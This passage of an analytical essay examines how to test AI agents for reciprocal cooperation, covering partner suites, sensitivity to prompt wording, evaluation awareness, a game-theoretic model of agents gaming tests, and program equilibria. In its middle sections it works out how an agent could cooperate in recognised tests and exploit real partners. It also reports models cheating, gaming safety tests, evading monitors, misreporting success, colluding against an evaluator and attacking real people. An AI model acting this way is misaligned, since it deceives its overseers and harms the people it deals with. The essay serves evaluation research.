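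An agent reciprocates only if it cooperates with partners who have cooperated, and always-cooperate has done so in every round. Defecting against it is therefore a failure of reciprocity, even if it earns more points. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat but exploits always-cooperate is responding to the threat of retaliation rather than to how its partner has behaved. That may be good enough for partners that can retaliate, but it doesn't protect those that can't, whether because they are weaker or because the relationship is about to end.

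Even a partner that would retaliate is safe from a selfish agent only if the agent thinks retaliation is likely enough. Grim trigger looks the same as always-cooperate until the agent defects. In a game with a 70 per cent chance of another round, an agent that cooperates throughout can expect to earn 10 points from the rest of the game with either partner. Defecting throughout would earn an expected 16.7 against always-cooperate and 7.3 against grim trigger. A selfish agent should therefore defect if it thinks the chance of facing always-cooperate is above 29 per cent. If the chance of another round were 95 per cent, that threshold would rise to 47 per cent.

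Jung and colleagues found something similar with reputations. Their models played single rounds with strangers who had public scores from −5 to +5. All the models tended to cooperate more with strangers who had better scores. But when the reasoning models were told that nobody would learn of their choice, they sometimes defected more often against strangers with a perfect +5 than against those with +4. The effect was small, but it suggests that a perfect score can make a partner more likely to be exploited when defection carries no penalty.

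Testers should report an agent's result against always-cooperate separately. If they average it with the other results, a selfish agent that has recognised it can exploit this partner can look the same as a confused one. They should also repeat the test with a prompt that doesn't ask the agent to maximise its points, to find out whether the instruction causes the exploitation.

### The same game in different words

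In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the prompt told each model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, keeping the meaning the same. Against always-cooperate, with the same payoffs for all three versions, GPT-5.2 never defected with the prose version and always defected with the table. The scores in an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues imply that it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds with the list.

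They also tried different descriptions of the game, such as one in moral terms, and different ways of showing the history of play. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
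| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Layout had the largest effect on three of the four models. Gemini's changes in the last two rows could be due to chance, as could the last-row figures for Claude and DeepSeek. The layout change cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2 per cent to 23.0 per cent, but a tester who had checked only DeepSeek might have concluded that layout hardly matters.

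The effect of switching from prose to a list also depended on the partner. The switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against the four scripted partners, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. One reason is that the model's defections can set off a run of retaliation from a copy, but not from three of the scripted partners, which play the same way whatever the model does. However, the copy also received the new layout, so the partner changed along with the wording. The 27-point figure is therefore the better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

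Scripted partners can therefore make an agent look more stable than it will be among other language models. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern as GPT-5.2, though for DeepSeek the effect was about 9 points smaller with a copy of itself than with the scripted partners. Running a suite in several layouts would at least show whether a pass depends on the wording. If it does, a later failure with a new partner may be unrelated to that partner.

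### New partners in new settings

Even a small change can end an agent's cooperation. Affonso told the models that each match would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time up to round nine, but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. The partners and the wording had not changed, so the difference must come from how each model treats the end of a match.

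Morri and colleagues also moved their agent to a new game, in which two players pick apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing. The ability to retaliate was less useful here, because dividing up the work matters more in this game than deterring a cheat. With a PPO learner as the partner, the switching agent's pair earned 16 points and the purely cooperative agent's pair earned 18, although the results varied so much between runs that the order could be chance. Both pairs did a little better than two PPO learners, which earned 14.

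The broadest test of agents with both new partners and new settings was the 2024 successor to the Melting Pot contest. It ran on Concordia, a platform where language-model agents talk and act in a story that another language model narrates. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show. The 25 teams wrote code that guided the same small language model, Gemma 2, so no team could win by using a more powerful model.

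The organisers then ran the entries in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. On a scale from the worst possible score to the best, the average was 0.426. Only five entries clearly beat a baseline agent that the organisers called rational, and most did about the same or worse. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase.

That drop has several possible explanations. The held-out scenarios had new background players, but they also had new times and places and different numbers of players. Some entries may have fitted the public scenarios too closely. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text or lost track of its goal, which would hurt an agent with any partner. To separate these causes, the organisers could have tested each entry with new players in a familiar scenario and with familiar players in a new one, as in the rock-paper-scissors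 experiment.

Before the contest began, the organisers labelled the skills that each scenario required, so they couldn't pick labels to suit the results. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 points. The best entries stood out mainly for persuasion. The worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is the skill closest to withholding cooperation from a defector. But the scores measure how well agents achieved mutual gains, so they don't show whether an agent treated good and bad partners differently. And since Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, a score of 0.426 is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

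### Why models cooperate

It would be easier to predict whether an agent will reciprocate with new partners if testers knew why it cooperates. An agent that cooperates to protect its reputation should stop when nobody is watching, while one that cares about its partner's welfare should continue. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed experiments in which such motives lead to different choices.

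The researchers told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. In each round, the model chose how many credits, or which tasks, it and another model would receive. They varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave as much weight to another model's credits as to its own if that model was a continuation or "fork" of itself, or had similar goals. It gave less weight to other partners' credits, but more when its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it cooperates with strangers mainly to get something in return. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved similarly, although it showed some concern for every partner.

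Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually treated the other model's credits as equal to its own and would accept being shut down to keep the other one running. Making its choices public changed little, so its cooperation doesn't seem to depend on reputation. It became less protective of a partner said to spend its spare credits on video games. It also favoured copies of itself when told that success meant a high average over many simulated runs.

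It can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to a new partner or only to new wording. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to be shut down so that a "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but it was almost never willing to do so for a "fork". The prompts were identical except for that word, and both described a copy with the same memory of events, so the model treated what was in practice the same partner as a different one.

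Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results will predict behaviour in new settings, because changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' choices. They expect developers to train more stable dispositions into future agents, since agents that work on their own for long periods will need them. Their experiment also can't show how an agent responds to being treated well or badly, because the other model never makes a move. Claude Fable's generosity towards almost everyone would be a strength with a cooperative partner but could be a weakness with one that defects. Finding out would require a test in which the partner can defect.

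## What does a pass show if the agent can recognise the test?

The agents discussed so far behaved differently with new partners because the partner, the wording or the game had changed. An agent could also do so because it has worked out that nobody is testing it any more. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". An agent that cooperates only when it recognises a test is mimicking reciprocity.

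### Why partner suites are easy to recognise

Language models have trained on the literature about the prisoner's dilemma, and even if a tester relabels the moves, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 still identify the game. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that AI systems train on much of the internet and may also have direct access to it, so they might recognise any benchmark. Useful benchmarks probably leave the most traces online, so the best-known partner suites may be the easiest to recognise.

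The partner's moves are another clue. Suppose a real partner defects in 5 per cent of rounds through error or impatience. It would complete 30 rounds without defecting only 21 per cent of the time, while always-cooperate would do so every time. Seeing 30 rounds without a defection therefore multiplies the odds of a test by nearly five.

Prompts can look artificial too. Few real assignments resemble one of Perrault and Wilder's prompts, in which the model has 9 credits, must pay 10 for upkeep at the end of the round, and is told that "There is no correct answer".

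A small network trained only to play one game has no concept of a test, but it can still respond to any feature that separates test partners from others. The winning Melting Pot team used such a feature to spot background players, though its rule was written by hand rather than learned.

### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a pass shows if the agent may be trying to pass. In their example, a company builds a coding assistant that can write either secure code or bad code (code with deliberate weaknesses). The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no bad code, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write bad code after release.

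The same numbers can describe a partner test. Each test or use becomes a match with a partner that trusts the agent, and "defect" means exploiting that trust. A trustworthy agent never does so. The company releases the agent only if it exploits nobody in 1,000 test matches. (This checks only half of reciprocity, since an agent that always cooperates would pass.)

In the simplest case, an exploitative agent exploits 1 per cent of its partners at random, both in tests and in use. Its chance of passing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass is very strong evidence that the agent is trustworthy. If an exploitative agent passed, it would exploit about 100 of its 10,000 real partners. The zero-failure bound also assumes that the agent treats later partners as it treated the sampled ones.

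Now suppose the agent always knows whether it is in a test. An exploitative agent can then cooperate with all 1,000 test partners and exploit all 10,000 real ones. Since both kinds of agent are certain to pass, the chance that the agent is exploitative stays at 50 per cent however many tests it passes. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The equivalent for a partner suite would be an agent that plays perfect tit-for-tat when it sees the usual payoffs but cheats a supplier who trusts it. Its pass would show that it is able to reciprocate, but not that it will do so with real partners.

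### Tests that the agent cannot recognise

In the third case, test matches look exactly like real ones. The agent has to choose one probability of exploiting its partner, p, and use it everywhere. Kovařík and colleagues give it 1 point for each real partner it exploits, u points for each real partner it cooperates with, and nothing if the company doesn't release it. Its expected total is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000.

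The first factor is the agent's chance of passing. With a higher p, the agent gains more from each real match but is less likely to be released. If u is zero, the best p is 1/1,001, or about one match in a thousand. The agent then passes about 37 per cent of the time, and if it passes, it exploits about 10 real partners. A pass lowers the chance that the agent is exploitative from 50 to 27 per cent.

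The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tests.

| Test matches | Best exploitation rate | Chance of passing | Partners exploited in 10,000 real matches after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 38% | 476 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 1 |

More tests hardly change the chance of catching this agent, because it responds by exploiting fewer partners, but the extra tests do reduce the harm it causes after it passes.

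The result also depends heavily on u. With the usual payoffs, u is 0.6. The agent then does best by never exploiting anyone, even if there is only one test, because it has too much to lose from failing. With 1,000 tests, some exploitation is worthwhile only if u is below about 0.001. Tests that an agent cannot recognise could therefore deter a selfish agent completely. But it would cooperate only because any partner might be a test, and it would exploit a partner it knew to be real.

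### When the agent recognises some matches

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an agent that is usually unsure whether it is in a test but sometimes finds a clue that could appear only in a test or only in real use. An exploitative agent should cooperate if it knows it is in a test and exploit any partner it knows is real. If it finds no clue, its best policy depends on where clues tend to appear. The table gives results for 1,000 tests, with u again at zero.

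| Tests recognised | Real matches recognised | Exploitation rate when unsure | Chance of passing | Partners exploited in 10,000 real matches after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 90% | None | 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | None | 99.9% | 37% | 9,990 |
| None | 1% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| None | 5% | 0 | 100% | 500 |

An agent that recognises 90 per cent of 1,000 tests takes a risk only in the other 100, so it acts much as if there were only 100 tests. Adding tests still helps in this case, because the agent will fail to recognise some of the new ones.

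Clues that a match is real are worse for the tester. An agent that recognises 1 per cent of real matches can pass every time by cooperating whenever it is unsure, then exploit only the partners it knows are real. With 20 tests, it would do better to sometimes exploit partners when it is unsure. It would then fail 54 per cent of the time, and exploit about 476 partners if it passed. With 99 or more tests, it does best to cooperate whenever it is unsure. It then always passes and exploits about 100 partners, however many tests are added.

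A partner suite can accidentally create such clues. If every test match lasts exactly ten rounds, an eleventh round can occur only in real use. An agent that never exploits anyone before round eleven would pass, however realistic the first ten rounds were. If 5 per cent of real matches run longer than ten rounds, the last row of the table applies.

### Which assumptions fit partner tests?

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the agent remembers nothing from one match to the next. Like resetting an agent between matches, this assumption fails if the agent keeps notes or continues to learn. The agent might then be able to tell from its notes that testing has ended. Testers could reduce this problem by giving the agent under test the kind of notes it would have after months of real use.

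The game also assumes that a misaligned agent cares only about what happens after release. An agent trained to earn points in the current match has no reason to hold back in a test, so it would exploit always-cooperate immediately and the suite would catch it. The more worrying cases apply only to an agent that gives up points now for opportunities later, or behaves as if it did.

The last important assumption is that a single exploitation means failure. Many tests have looser pass marks. If an agent only has to cooperate after nine in ten of its partner's cooperative moves, it can exploit the tenth without risking failure. Kovařík and colleagues represent such opportunities with a third action, "pretend", which serves the agent as well as possible without risk of detection. A misaligned agent then always prefers pretending to real compliance. In a reciprocity test, it might pass off an unprovoked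 defection as a reply to an ambiguous move by its partner.

### How often do current models suspect a test?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

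Other measurements give very different percentages, partly because they count different things. The table combines the UK AISI result with figures from Anthropic's reports, as given in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology), *Evaluation Awareness* (IAPS) and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (a forum post by cheema, 2026).

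| Claude model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it was aware of the evaluation | 2.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

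Opus 4.6's predecessor recognised 72 per cent of evaluations and disclosed its awareness 11 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 recognised more evaluations but disclosed its awareness less often. Testers who relied on these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for all six, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore carry information about the distinction even if its output never mentions it.

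Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. None of these figures come from repeated games with scripted partners, where awareness might be higher.

### Suspecting a test is not the same as acting on it

The 96 per cent figure describes what Mythos 5.2 thought about during a test. To tell whether those thoughts could help it distinguish tests from real use, we would also need to know how often they occur in real use. If it wondered about evaluations in 90 per cent of real cases, having the thought would raise the odds that it was in a test by only 7 per cent.

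An agent that recognises every test may still treat all its partners alike. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and notes that Anthropic, in its published guidance, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A pass from an invariant agent is as informative as a pass from an agent that can't tell it is being tested. cheema criticises the 43 per cent figure because Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

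Several studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between the two settings. It also cites work in which models that mentioned the evaluation behaved much as they otherwise would.

An informal experiment on two recent Claude models shows how quickly this can change. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

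| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. Still, a tester who had studied only the older model would have wrongly concluded that the line would make little difference to the newer one.

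A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

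In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that sees a payoff table may take the test as a measure of strategic skill and exploit a partner that always cooperates to score well, although it would have treated a real customer fairly. Recognising the test can therefore cause a fail as well as a pass. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a related possibility, that a model behaves badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

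But testers shouldn't be quick to excuse a fail because the agent thought it was being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agent that exploits a partner because "it's only a script" could make the same mistake about a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

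Good behaviour remains harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Testers would face the same question if a new version of an agent exploited fewer partners in a suite.

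Evaluators could start by running the suite with and without a line that calls it a benchmark. A large difference would show that the agent is sensitive to being tested. No difference would be ambiguous, because the agent might have recognised the game without the line. A better experiment would also reduce the agent's awareness that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

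### More realistic partners

Testers can make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI has built simulations of the work that models do inside AI companies, and used them to test whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research. A tester of reciprocity could similarly replace the payoff table with several months of orders that the agent places with a supplier. Delivering on time would count as cooperation and quietly lowering quality as defection. The tester could still control the supplier's behaviour, but would find it harder to judge whether the agent's response was fair, since a buyer may have good reasons to cancel an order.

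Kovařík and colleagues think it is an open question whether tests can stay realistic enough to go unrecognised as AI improves. More capable AI will help testers build convincing scenarios, but it will also be better at telling fiction from reality. Making tests realistic also doesn't remove clues that appear only in real use. A company could remove those by limiting real use to match the tests, for example by ending every real match after ten rounds or passing all partners' messages through the same form.

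### Tests hidden in ordinary use

Testers can also place test partners among the real ones after the agent is released. Suppose one partner in a hundred on a trading platform is a test, and the operator withdraws the agent as soon as it exploits a test partner. If the agent can't tell the partners apart, each exploitation has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, so on average it exploits at most 99 real partners first. With one test partner in ten, the figure is 9. These limits hold however rarely the agent exploits anyone. They fail if real partners have some feature that test partners lack, because the agent can then exploit only partners with that feature.

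A simpler option is to study real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of evading monitors, and about 2 per cent severe cases of misrepresenting success. An operator that kept similar records of an agent's dealings could compare how often the agent returned cooperation in real use and in the suite. A large gap would be direct evidence that the suite is a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use.

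Real use has its own limits as evidence. The operator cannot choose what partners do, so a rare situation such as a long feud followed by a repair may never come up. By the time a problem appears in the records, it has already harmed some partners. Observation can also affect records of real use, because an agent may know that somebody is watching. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told about a monitor.

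### Are trained agents strategic enough for this to matter?

Many trained agents probably aren't trying to pass the test. A small network that sees only the last few moves cannot plan for its release, and the simple model with a fixed defection rate may describe it well. The studies that found little difference between settings suggest the same was roughly true of many language models until recently.

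But an agent can come to behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms that reproduced and mutated. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast reproduction, so they checked each organism's rate in test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else. A developer who repeatedly discards agents that exploit test partners could produce the same result, because this removes only the exploitation that the tests reveal.

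Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent is trustworthy, a 40 per cent chance that it exploits 1 per cent of partners at random, and a 10 per cent chance that it exploits only partners it knows are real. After 1,000 clean test matches, the second possibility is almost ruled out, and the chance that the agent is exploitative has fallen from 50 to about 17 per cent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the third possibility, so another 1,000 matches of the same kind would leave that chance at about 17 per cent.

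## What besides partner tests could verify a reciprocal disposition?

To lower that 17 per cent, the tester needs a different kind of evidence. The agent's partners need it too, because while an auditor only decides whether to approve the agent, a partner must choose a move, and whether cooperating makes sense depends on what the agent will do. If partners can't tell a reciprocating agent from an exploitative one, they have no reason to treat the reciprocating agent better.

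### Gauthier on being recognised

David Gauthier made a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move that earns it the most, so it defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with players it takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. This differs a little from reciprocity because the constrained maximiser responds to its partner's disposition, and there may be no past conduct to respond to.

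Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and gets exploited. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average scores are

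constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq.

Both start from the 1 point for mutual defection. Cooperation adds 2 points, being exploited subtracts 1, and exploiting someone adds 4. Constrained maximisers therefore do better only if p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). The table gives the scores when half the population is constrained.

| How well players can see one another's dispositions | p | q | Constrained | Straightforward |
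|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (transparent) | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fairly well (translucent) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Poorly (translucent) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Not at all (opaque), and constrained players trust everyone | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Even when recognition is fairly good, constrained maximisers may not do better if they are rare. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, they must make up more than a fifth of the population to do better.

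Partners could use a pass in a partner suite to recognise a cooperative agent. But if exploitative agents can recognise the tests and always pass, partners who trust every agent with a pass are in the last row of the table. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, observes that if one could deceive others, it would be best to appear to have a cooperative disposition while remaining self-interested.

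Recognising a disposition is also of little use if the agent can drop it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) considers a player who moves second. Once the first player has cooperated, the second gains nothing more from being disposed to reciprocate, so a self-interested player would drop the disposition and defect. MacIntosh concludes that a disposition guarantees nothing to others unless it is permanent. For a trained agent, evidence about one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is therefore useful to a partner only if the operator can't swap or retrain them before the agent has reciprocated.

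### Programs that read each other's code

People cannot inspect one another's dispositions directly, but programs can come closer. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a paper from 1984.

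The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each earns 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code would make the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works.

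Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more tolerant rule in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, and it can't be exploited as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

When two copies of this program meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the problem. It applies when a formal system can prove that if a statement has a proof, the statement is true. In that case the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument for a version that searches for proofs up to a fixed length goes roughly as follows:

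1. Take the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".
2. If the statement has a short enough proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2.
4. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement therefore has a short enough proof if the limit is high. Both programs find it and cooperate.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check this result and many others. They also found pairings whose outcome depends on an open problem about the length of proofs. The search for a proof always ends, but they call it computationally impractical to run. They proved what the programs would do instead of running them.

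### A program that simulates its partner

A program could also run its partner's code to see what the partner does. But if the partner does the same, the two programs can enter an endless loop and never make a move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes.

The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids endless simulation by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at its partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner playing against the program itself and copies the partner's move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat.

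A partner that always defects earns 5 points when the program cooperates unconditionally and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. This is less than the 3 points from cooperating when ε is below one half.

| ε | Always-defect earns | The program earns against always-defect | Average number of runs when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 20 |
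| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

The last column shows the number of runs needed to choose one program's move. A low ε makes exploitation less profitable but requires more computing. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the program's drawbacks. A partner that defects only some of the time is harder to deter than one that always defects. If ε is 0.4, a partner that cooperates five times in six earns 3.02 points, slightly more than it would by always cooperating. Setting ε at one third or lower removes that advantage.

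Unlike a partner suite, the simulation tests the encounter that is about to happen. The simulated partner plays against the program itself, so the program doesn't need to infer how it will be treated from how the partner treats tit-for-tat. The method also works across different designs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that two programs that act the same get the same treatment, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with proof-based programs.

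This approach requires a guarantee that the code the program reads is the code the partner will run. The simulation must also be faithful, so for a language model it would need the same weights, instructions, tools and notes from earlier dealings. A partner that can tell it is in a simulation can cooperate there and defect in the real game, which earns it 5 points every time. Companies may also refuse to share their models' weights. Even if they agreed, a hostile partner could search a private copy of the agent for moves that exploit it. A third party could run both agents instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

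Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as a reciprocating agent should, though researchers in this field often regard that as a flaw. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, covers how to avoid it. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote a program that exploits unconditional cooperators, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as successful, so success in these games doesn't guarantee reciprocity.

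### How much does a partner need to see?

Partners will rarely see all of an agent's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens if each player can change its program's move in the real encounter without changing anything the other player sees. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome in which neither player randomises between programs is then mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example, because an agent can behave differently on every input outside the test set. The lookalike agents described earlier do exactly this. A published test record can therefore deter exploitation in a single encounter only if the agent can't distinguish the real partner from a test partner. (In a repeated game, the threat of later retaliation can still support cooperation.)

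Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received partial information about which program they faced. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removed. A program cooperated if its estimated chance of facing a suitable partner met a required threshold.

When that level was 80 per cent, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47, but one appeared at 0.48, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the type of information, when programs required only a 50 per cent chance, and full transparency when they required certainty. These figures depend on the choice of eight programs, and the sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the open problem in proof length. If that assumption is false, high transparency still produces full cooperation,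 but there is no single threshold. As in Gauthier's calculation, partners can cooperate without being fully transparent to each other.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies an even simpler signal, a single number for how alike two players are. This signal might suit agents that know only that they run on related models. But similarity is weak evidence of reciprocity, since two exploitative agents may also be very alike.

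Making agents visible to one another could help them collude against people. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation mainly because it could take this form. They cite reports of a 2026 incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Showing an agent's code to an auditor instead of to other agents avoids this risk, but it doesn't help a partner who can't rely on the auditor.

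### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with the full code, an auditor has no procedure that can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is disposed to reciprocate. In the 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that this limit applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

No procedure can determine for every agent whether it will always play tit-for-tat. For any computation, such as a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, one can write an agent that runs the first n steps before round n. If the computation has finished by then, the agent defects, and otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. The agent always makes a move, but it plays tit-for-tat forever only if the computation never finishes. A procedure that could check every agent for tit-for-tat could therefore determine whether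 any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The theorem still leaves an auditor several options:

- The auditor can check a particular program. Plain tit-for-tat takes a few lines of code, and anyone can prove what it does.
- The auditor can limit the length of the match, which leaves a finite number of decision points to check.
- The auditor can accept only agents of a restricted kind, such as finite-state machines, for which a complete procedure exists.
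- The auditor can use a procedure that sometimes answers "don't know". The proof-based program above works this way, and defects whenever it fails to find a proof.
- The auditor can ask the developer to supply a proof with the agent. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Language-model agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean, and Lean checked every theorem.

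If a trained network has a fixed number of possible inputs, an auditor could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle. There are usually too many inputs to try.

### Checking small policies completely

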